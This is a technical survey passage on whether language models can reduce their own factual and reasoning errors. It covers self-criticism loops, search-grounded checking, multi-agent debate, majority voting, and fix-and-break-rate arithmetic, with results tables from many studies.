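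Naming the fault helped. An automatic measure rated whether each answer agreed with the reference text, on a scale from −1 to 1. ChatGPT's direct answers scored 0.59 and the full loop 0.68. When Ji and colleagues replaced the instruction about factuality with a plain request to refine the text, the score fell to 0.55, below that of the direct answers. (A version that rated each sentence separately still favoured the loop.)

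Any gain here came from the questions and scores, since the model saw no outside evidence. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, later tested a simpler loop and found almost no gain. They told GPT-4o to review its reasoning on multiple-choice questions and correct any errors, for up to ten rounds. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on American licensing exams and fell from 70.8% to 69.0% on PubMedQA. On 244 Spanish exam questions, it ended with two fewer right answers. In more than 85% of cases, GPT-4o accepted its first answer at once. It reviewed each answer as a whole, so these results don't rule out a gain from asking separate questions about each claim.

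### Adding a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest early comparison between asking a model to check its own draft and having it look things up. The model drafts an answer, then criticises and revises it up to three times. For each critique, it writes search queries and bases its criticism on short extracts from the web pages that Google returns. In a control condition, the researchers kept the same prompts but removed the search engine, so the model had to write the "evidence" itself.

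The table gives ChatGPT's F1 scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Dataset | Draft | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

CRITIC's average gain was 2.3 points without search and 7.7 with it, so about 70% of the improvement came from search. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, CRITIC gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. Searching after the draft also worked better than ReAct, which searches while the model works out its answer. ChatGPT's average score was 8.2 points higher with CRITIC.

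Evidence also improves detection. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, even though one paragraph can't cover everything in a biography.

Self-checks still have some use when a model is given retrieved text. In a question-answering test, Mündler and colleagues detected contradictions in 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without retrieved text and in 12.7% with it. The contradictions in answers with retrieved text often arose when that text was irrelevant or lacked the crucial fact.

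Later researchers have combined the two approaches. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds retrieval to Chain-of-Verification because a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answers. *PAVE* (2026) extracts separate pieces of evidence from retrieved documents and checks whether they support the draft's conclusion. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes RARR, which edits unsupported claims to fit the evidence while trying to preserve the original meaning. The review recommends that tests of revision report how many claims gain support and also how much of the original's supported content survives, which can't be measured from CRITIC's short answers.

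### Tests on newer models

Polat and colleagues ran the most direct recent comparison. They gave 528 prompts about chemicals and materials to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Working without tools, each model criticised and revised its own answer in one condition and used Chain-of-Verification in another. In a third, a program compared each claim with scientific databases and, if they disagreed, gave the model the reference value and had it answer again.

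Self-criticism changed the error rates for molecular formulas and crystal symmetry by at most one percentage point. It raised errors in formation energies from 31% to 38%, making 55 right answers wrong and correcting 35 wrong ones. Polat and colleagues report that Chain-of-Verification did no better on any type of claim. The database check cut errors in molecular formulas from 22% to 4%, so the gain in this experiment came entirely from the database evidence.

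They also worked out what determines the size of the gain. Write e₀ for the error rate before correction and e₁ for the rate after it. Let d be the share of wrong claims that the check detects, r the share of detected errors that the model then repairs, and b the break rate, which is the share of right claims that become wrong. Then:

```
e₁  =  e₀ · (1 − d · r)  +  (1 − e₀) · b
```

The product d · r is the fix rate, the share of wrong claims that become right. For molecular formulas, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. If no right claims become wrong, the equation predicts an error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Once a model had the reference value, it repaired 80% to 97% of detected errors on every type of claim, so the gain depended mostly on detection.

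The database check caught only 19% of the errors in formation energies. Polat and colleagues added a test of agreement between samples, which raised detection to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or rose. Only 46% of the answers that the models rewrote after a warning were right. The warning prompted another attempt without supplying the missing value, so the models often produced another wrong one.

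This seems to conflict with the gains that Dhuliawala and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ in two ways that probably matter. Llama 65B had often learned where a politician was born but had not used the fact, whereas a model may never have learned the formula of a recently discovered drug. Dropping doubtful names also makes a list more accurate, but a model asked for one formula has nothing to drop unless it declines to answer.

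The database also helped some models more than others. Errors in molecular formulas fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek. Claude went from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 0%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The stronger models had more room to improve on the half-lives of 63 isotopes, some very obscure. The check raised Claude's accuracy on these from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5's from 82% to 93%, but neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

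### Errors in the check itself

A check against evidence can also reject true claims. In *Grounded verification*, the program at first flagged 116 values as wrong for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. In 107 of those cases the model had given a correct experimental value, but the database held calculated values, which are typically one to two electronvolts lower. Changing those answers to match the database would have made them less accurate.

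*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against European cardiology guidelines and rewrites claims that the guidelines appear to contradict. The system corrected 64.4% of the confirmed hallucinations, but the correction step introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers. The checker still rejected 76 claims in those answers, 27 of which had never been wrong. When the checker rejects a true claim, the model has to rewrite it to meet a demand that the evidence can't support. The researchers conclude that the checker's reliability limits the system more than the quality of the rewriting does.

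Correct claims don't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Polat and colleagues tested a model on 52 tasks whose answers depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. Accuracy was 80% when a program checked only the underlying facts and 83% with no check, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the flagged claims had no bearing on the answer, and the program did not check the arithmetic that followed. When the program also calculated the final quantity and gave the model the result if the two disagreed, accuracy rose to 90%.

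## Arguing the opposite case: opposing roles and debate

A model asked whether its own answer is right usually approves it, as GPT-4o did in the medical test described above and ChatGPT did with most of its wrong maths solutions. If the model is instead told to argue against the answer, it has to write objections, including some that a neutral question would be unlikely to produce.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 answer questions from two datasets, reflect on each answer and revise it. More than half of the wrong final answers were wrong first answers that the model had kept. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, call this failure to correct a wrong answer "degeneration of thought". They ran self-reflection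 for five rounds and found that each new round rarely contradicted the one before, even when the first answer was wrong.

A model told to object to an answer has to do so even when the answer is right, so the instruction can lead it to spoil more right answers as well as correct more wrong ones. Each method below therefore needs some way to reject bad objections.

### One side ordered to disagree

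Liang and colleagues give one model three roles. The affirmative side answers the question. The negative side receives the instruction "You disagree with the affirmative side's points. Provide your reasons and answer." A judge reads both and decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution. If it has, the debate stops. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds, and then the judge extracts an answer from the whole exchange.

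One of their questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, but the model gave the more tempting answer, three, and kept it after self-reflection. In the debate, the negative side objected that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, and the judge accepted four. On 200 arithmetic questions with similarly tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a plain prompt, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate.

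An instruction to disagree on every point produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, but a milder instruction gave better translations in a second test. Forcing the debate to continue after the first round made the translations worse. When GPT-4 judged debates between itself and GPT-3.5, it favoured the GPT-4 side whichever role that side had. Liang and colleagues interpret this as bias towards itself, although GPT-4's translations may have been better.

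Fang and colleagues assign a defender to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. They first prompt the model to explain why a given answer is correct, so it has to produce a justification even if no valid one exists. They then instruct a critic, the devil's advocate, to "persuade the agent that the answer is incorrect." The defender replies, and a judge compares the exchanges for all the answers. GPT-3.5 plays every role.

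They tested this on Hover, a set of claims to mark true or false. For claims that take three steps to check, the method had an F1 score of 67.6 out of 100, compared with 61.1 for one answer with step-by-step reasoning and 59.9 for self-reflection. The method works because defenders of the wrong verdict give way more often than defenders of the right one, but the gap is not large. The rates were about 34% and 24%, although the prompt had told both to hold their position.

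The cross-examination accounted for most of the gain in accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Accuracy was 79.3% with cross-examination, 75.0% when the judge saw only the opening justifications, and 74.7% for a single answer with reasoning.

The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, and a request to write a biography has no such list. The number of model runs also grows with the list, from seven per round for a true-or-false claim to sixteen for a question with five options.

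### Copies that read one another's answers

In the best-known form of debate, no model is told to disagree. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question independently. Each copy then received the others' answers and was asked to use them as advice and give an updated response. Most of the experiments used two rounds, with no judge and no early stopping.

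Their factual tests included biographies of 524 computer scientists and 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Method | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.0% | 63.9% |
| One answer, then self-reflection | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| Debate | 73.8% | 71.1% |

The gain on MMLU could be chance, because the margins of error are nearly five points on each side. The gain on biographies is more solid. Du and colleagues observed that the copies tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and then to leave those facts out. Debate here works much like the consistency checks in the previous section, except that the model compares the versions itself.

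The scoring favours such omissions. ChatGPT checked each fact from a reference biography against the generated one and answered yes, no or uncertain, and the researchers ignored the uncertain verdicts. A biography may therefore lose no points for omitting a birthplace, and it loses none for inventing a prize the reference never mentions. The 7.8-point gain shows fewer conflicts with the reference, but not necessarily fewer hallucinations.

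Du and colleagues also found the copies "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates still ended with every copy confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Learning from a deliberately flawed solution

*CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses opposing roles to improve the model's instructions. A solver works through a problem in numbered steps. A challenger then writes a plausible solution to the same problem with a deliberate flaw, such as a skipped step, a confused concept, a vague inference or a wrong step hidden in fluent prose. A third role compares the two solutions, turns the weakness into a general rule for the solver, and designs a different kind of flaw for the next cycle. The same model plays all three roles, and the process stops after three cycles.

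In one example, the solver must solve √(x − 1) = x − 3. It squares both sides and answers 2 and 5 without checking them, although 2 doesn't satisfy the original equation. The challenger's solution also skips this check. Comparing the two solutions produces an instruction to test every candidate against the original conditions, and the solver then answers only 5. The final answer comes from one run with the improved prompt, without the challenger.

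With GPT-4o-mini, CAP-CoT averaged 82.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 73.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 74.4% for Self-Refine and 78.9% for a form of debate. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it scored 83.1%, while step-by-step reasoning scored 67.2%. None of the six benchmarks measures unsupported statements in long text.

In an ablation on MATH, a set of competition problems, ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 78.3% and the solver's more careful starting prompt scored 82.5%. Adding feedback raised this to 83.8%, and adding the flawed solutions raised it to 87.2%. Nearly half of the total gain came from the better starting prompt, while the challenger's flawed solutions added 3.4 points. Starting with any one of the four types of flaw gave between 86.5% and 86.9%, so the choice hardly mattered.

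Chen and colleagues don't say whether the three cycles are repeated for each question. If they are, each answer takes ten runs of the model, twice as many as the five-answer vote they compare it with, which averaged 75.5%.

### Spending the same computation on a vote

A debate among three copies of a model over three rounds takes nine runs, so comparing it with a single answer favors debate. A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, a 2022 method that samples several independent answers to the same question and picks the most common one.

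Voting can improve accuracy without any discussion. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its answers are independent, the majority of nine answers will be right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 27% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer the model gives more often. In Fang and colleagues' test, six of the seven samples gave the same wrong answer in about 40% of the errors left after a vote.

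Many debates end in a vote too, which makes it hard to tell what the discussion contributed. To separate the two, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, counted the votes of five agents (here, copies of the same model) before any discussion. On seven benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote on the first answers. For a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also took less computation, because it used only the debates' opening answers. On one factual test, professional medicine questions, Qwen did slightly better with debate (up to 81.6%) than with a vote (79.4%), while Llama did better with a vote.

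Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability p, and its current belief carries the weight of A earlier answers. It reads n answers from others who are equally likely to be right, and adds them to its tally. On average np of them are correct, so:

```
expected new p  =  (A·p + n·p) / (A + n)  =  p
```

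Individual debates can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts average out to zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly the same from round to round.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, but the main reason to hold a debate is that a correct argument should persuade more often than a wrong one. Some evidence suggests that it does. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But voting improved results at least as much with the same number of answers.

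They compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers, using 23 open models:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

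Only the difference between debate and voting on CommonsenseQA was statistically significant. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each agent had to reread the others' answers. In a separate test with teams of different models, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that had made debate look worse than it was. Some transcripts grew so long that the model had no room left to reply, and the scoring program counted the empty answers as wrong. In one comparison, fixing this reduced debate's deficit against voting from 1.84 points to 0.06. Earlier studies that didn't check for empty answers may have underrated debate with models that write long chains of reasoning.

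Other comparisons have found similar results. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six runs per question. No method significantly beat a single answer with step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of benchmark and model. The method from Liang and colleagues did worst. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 51.9% on MATH, compared with 72.9% for a single reasoned answer and 74.0% for a vote among several answers. Debate usually beat a plain prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, which helps explain the more favourable results in earlier papers.

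*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that debate and voting differed by less than one percentage point when both had the same token limit. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate came out slightly ahead on average, with many wins mostly offset by losses. A system might therefore do better by using debate only on the questions where it helps, if those can be identified in advance.

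Debate can also be less accurate than self-correction. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model scored 60.7% on hard MMLU questions with debate, using 17,401 tokens per question. When it corrected its own answers in isolation, it scored 66.7% with 6,170 tokens. A single longer answer, prompted with an instruction to try several approaches and verify the result, matched that score with 619 tokens.

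### Mixing different models

One reply to these results is that copies of the same model can correct few of each other's mistakes, because they share the same gaps and misconceptions. In a small test by Du and colleagues, ChatGPT solved 14 of 20 maths problems and Google's Bard solved 11, but together they solved 17 by debating. Zhang and colleagues had each agent use a model picked at random from a varied set, and this improved every debate method they tried.

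A vote can also combine answers from several models, however. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. Mixing models helped weak teams, some of which beat their best member by ten points or more, but voting produced that benefit more often than debate did.

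Exceptions included teams made up entirely of strong models, which did 0.44 points better with debate, and one type of five-agent team, which gained 2.8 points on MMLU. The largest model in the study had 109 billion parameters, so these results don't establish how debate would affect the strongest models of late 2026.

The rule for ending the debate may also matter. According to *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), requiring agents to reach agreement improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while a final vote improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks. Another option is to have each agent verify the others' answers before giving a new one, as the main prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) does. The usual prompt asks the agent to compare the answers and revise if needed.

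### Why long text is harder to vote on

A vote requires answers that can match. Nine runs may give the same letter on a multiple-choice question, but they will almost never produce the same biography. Du and colleagues left voting out of their factual tests for this reason. (It would have been easy on MMLU, where every answer is a letter.)

Choi and colleagues faced the same problem when they had five agents summarise news articles. They reported the best agent's score in each round instead of using a vote. Debate added little. The word-overlap score ROUGE-1 went from 0.276 before the debate to 0.283 after three rounds, and ROUGE-L fell slightly. Choosing the best agent required reference summaries, which nobody has for a new article, so the test doesn't show that a vote would have worked.

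Ferreira and colleagues repeated the biography task with 40 computer scientists. Models that took no part in the debates judged whether a reference article supported or contradicted each claim, and claims that the article neither supported nor contradicted didn't count. Single biographies scored 54.6% and debated ones 55.6%, a much smaller gain than the one Du and colleagues reported. Nine independent biographies scored 64.6% when the researchers pooled all their claims and scored them together, without voting on claims or removing any. They acknowledge that part of the lead comes from pooling, which reduces the effect of one unusually bad draft. A reader who wants a biography can't use nine pooled drafts, and picking one at random would lose that advantage.

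A closer equivalent would be to split the drafts into claims and keep those that most drafts support. This would extend SelfCheckGPT's method from detecting errors to writing text, but it raises problems that a vote on short answers avoids. A draft may omit the councillor's law degree without contradicting it. If four drafts give her birthplace as London and five give it as England, the program must determine whether they agree. Claims that most drafts share are also likely to be the most typical, so a strict majority rule could remove rare but true details and make the text more generic. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping long answers by similarity of meaning, which would help with differences in wording but not with omissions.

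Debate avoids some of these difficulties because a model can compare two drafts, detect conflicts and write a new one. Debate could also check individual claims in a finished text. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a system that uses debate to check long answers for factual errors. According to the paper, a confidently wrong agent can lead the others to a false consensus, and running several models adds to the cost.

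## Whether a model can find its own errors

A low score, a checking question or an opponent's argument can lead a model to change its answer. This helps if the answer was wrong and hurts if it was right, so the net effect depends on how many right and wrong answers the model started with and how often it changes each kind.

### Adding up fixes and breaks

Write a for the share of answers that are right before the challenge. The fix rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then:

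```
change in accuracy  =  (1 − a)·c  −  a·b
```

This is the equation Polat and colleagues used for errors in chemistry, rewritten for accuracy. Suppose the fix rate is 0.3 and the break rate is 0.1. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 has 40 wrong ones. The challenge fixes 12 of those and breaks 6 of the right ones, for a gain of 6 points. A model that starts with 90 right answers gains 3 and loses 9, so its accuracy falls by 6 points. The two effects cancel out at 75%. In general, the challenge helps only if:

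```
a  <  c / (b + c)
```

A more accurate model has more right answers that a challenge can turn wrong, and fewer wrong answers to fix. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a model with 75% accuracy stays at 75% if the share of wrong answers it fixes is three times the share of right answers it turns wrong, and that at 95% accuracy the ratio must be 19. At 95%, turning more than about 5.3% of right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if the challenge fixes every wrong answer.

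More rounds don't solve this. If the rates stay the same, accuracy approaches c/(b + c) from above or below. In the example, that limit is 75%. The weaker model rises from 60% to 66% and then 69.6%, while the stronger one falls from 90% to 84% and then 80.4%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula of this form for accuracy after any number of rounds.

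The equation is exact for a completed experiment, but it only roughly predicts the results of a new one because it assumes that the rates stay fixed. A better model may change fewer right answers to wrong ones, and its remaining errors may be harder to fix. Reitich tested the assumption on arithmetic problems that a model solved again after reading another model's solution. When the mix of easy and hard problems changed, predictions from a single pair of rates missed the actual accuracy by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the average error to 3.8 points.

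### Self-correction without the answer key

Huang and colleagues' experiments show how much the break rate matters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had up to two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K (school maths), CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, whose factual questions the models had to answer from memory. In one condition, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the loop once the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether its answer was right.

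| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Using the answer key makes the break rate zero, because the loop never changes a right answer. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, the key also shows the model which options are wrong. A program that eliminated each rejected option and picked another at random would correct half of the wrong answers within two tries. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach about 88%, so the model's 89.7% is hardly better than random guessing among the remaining options.

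Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonsenseQA because the wrong options look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

The evidence that self-correction fails to help stronger models is clearer than the evidence that it harms them. GPT-4 got six fewer HotpotQA questions right, but it was tested on only 100. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer answer right out of 200 on each of the other two tests after two rounds of self-correction.

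Totals like these also don't show how often a model corrects its wrong answers or spoils its right ones. In its first round on GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich points out that it had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 answers from right to wrong. It could have fixed anywhere from none to all of the nine.

Huang and colleagues also found that, in Self-Refine's given-words task, the challenge prompt spelled out the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% in their rerun. When they put the fuller requirements in the first prompt, the draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

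### Finding an error and repairing it

A model could fail to correct an answer because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). The leading models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five reasoning tasks. The difficulty was in finding errors, as it was in Polat and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

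*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution for comparison.

A model can also repair errors it would not have recognised. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong solutions to school maths problems from three older models. Each model judged whether its solutions were correct and, in a separate test, tried to repair them. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and repaired 29.1%, presumably because working through a problem again sometimes gives a different answer. Li used only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect recognition score, and the experiment could not measure how often the models would have changed correct solutions to wrong ones.

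Li also asked the models to locate their errors and then gave them those locations as hints. The share of errors repaired fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. Tyen and colleagues had supplied true locations, so bad hints probably misled the models in Li's test. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three and repaired the smallest share of its errors without hints, 16.7%. Li takes this as a sign that stronger models make deeper errors. That would weaken the case for self-challenge, but 30 errors are too few to establish it.

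Some models rarely reject their own answers, even when many are wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, could keep or change each of its answers to 1,319 maths problems. It explicitly kept 869 and gave no clear verdict on another 432, which the program kept by default, although only 533 of its answers were right.

The review *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work showing successful self-correction on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. It did find that self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning for correction, and in a few tasks unusually well suited to it.

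### The same error from the user and from the model

Whether a model detects an error can depend on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One model explained that the answer was 2 when a user's message gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but when its own reply began with "The answer is 3", it ended the reply there without correcting the error.

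Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

```
blind spot  =  1  −  (final accuracy, error in model's reply) / (final accuracy, error in user's message)
```

When errors appeared in their own replies, 14 open models without reasoning training failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of those they corrected when the errors came from a user. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 out of 100 errors from a user would correct about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. The models must have known enough to correct the errors they missed this way, because they corrected them for the user.

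Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while data written by reasoning models contains many. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from such data cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

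Adding "Wait" seems to be a very easy way to make a model challenge its own output. But every reply in the test contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The planted errors were also easier to correct than natural ones. When Tsui collected models' own errors in maths and factual answers and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

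This low figure matters for self-challenge because most loops already return the draft to the model in a new prompt, much as if a user had sent it. Doing so can remove the blind spot, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

### Why a model approves its own mistakes

Models also tend to accept their own errors more often than other models' errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

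The researchers then adjusted for differences in how readily models accept answers in general and how convincing the errors are. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Stronger models show a similar pattern. *PROVE* (2026) describes a method for detecting wrong answers to medical image questions and tests it with GPT-5.4 and models from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. Each model was worst at detecting errors in its own answers. The pooled AUROC was 0.82 when a different model checked the answers and 0.73 when models checked their own. GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 on its own answers, while the others scored about 0.65.

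This preference probably has little to do with recognising who wrote the answer. If a model misreads a shadow as a tumour when it answers, it is likely to misread the same shadow when it checks. Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answer, as in factored Chain-of-Verification. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Hiding the first answer isn't enough, because the second attempt still relies on the same weights and the same image.

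A narrower test worked better. The researchers had the model identify one visible detail that would separate its answer from a rival, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This led it to withdraw 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. Without such a test, after five rounds of ordinary checking and revision, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

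Leniency is a particular problem for methods that use scores, such as ChallengeMe. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that when models rated their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues mathematically that if every round of criticism shares the same blind spots, repeated approval is not independent evidence that an answer is right.

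### When checking is easier than answering

Self-challenge can still work if checking an answer is easier than producing it, and logic puzzles are the clearest case. Solving a SAT problem means finding true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. That may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed solution only means going through the list. A small sudoku is similar, although the model has to be good enough to do the check. In *Mind the Gap*, the largest Qwen-2 model solved only 8.8% of 4-by-4 sudokus, but keeping just the solutions it approved raised accuracy by 17 points, while the smaller models gained nothing from this.

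A model has no comparable procedure for checking facts such as a councillor's degree. *Mind the Gap* tested models on 3,610 trivia questions and found that filtering answers by each model's own judgement improved accuracy by less than one point at every model size.

Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it, as with a name on the tip of the tongue. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and some that had not yet trained enough confirmed facts they almost never produced. With even less exposure to the facts, they could neither confirm nor state them.

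The same stages appeared in models from OpenAI and Google. Stock prices were well covered on the web, basketball scores less so, and winning lottery numbers hardly at all. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

Suppose the model checked its own scores that well and abstained whenever it rejected one. Of 100 answers, it would keep 40 of the 50 right ones and only 6 of the 50 wrong ones. Its accuracy, as tests usually measure it, would fall from 50% to 40%, but 87% of the answers it still gave would be right. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, its total would rise from 0 to 34. This is the best case for self-challenge on facts, and it depends on the model abstaining, because rejecting a score doesn't supply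 the right one.

The calculation is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, whereas a model's own errors are answers to which it already assigns a high probability. That may also be why *Mind the Gap*, which tested models on their own answers, found almost no benefit, though its models were older and had no further tuning. Near misses were harder to reject in another of Davidson and colleagues' tests, about weekly music charts, where models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later.

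Outdated facts cause a related problem. When the researchers retrained models on a new answer to a question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still confirmed it as correct. A model asked to check either answer would therefore accept it.

### Fix and break rates on newer models

Two studies from 2026 report enough detail to work out both rates. The table's break-even column gives the accuracy above which the same rates would lower accuracy. The first six rows come from Stav and colleagues, who used logic problems (SAT), open-ended reasoning tasks from the benchmark BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The last two rows come from Zhang, who used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading comprehension questions.

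| Model and test | Before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 76% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | 13.5% |
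| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 37% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 21% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |

Self-correction worked best on the logic problems, where it produced large gains and broke almost no correct answers. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks whose answers are easier to verify. The correlation was 0.65, with other models judging how verifiable each task was.

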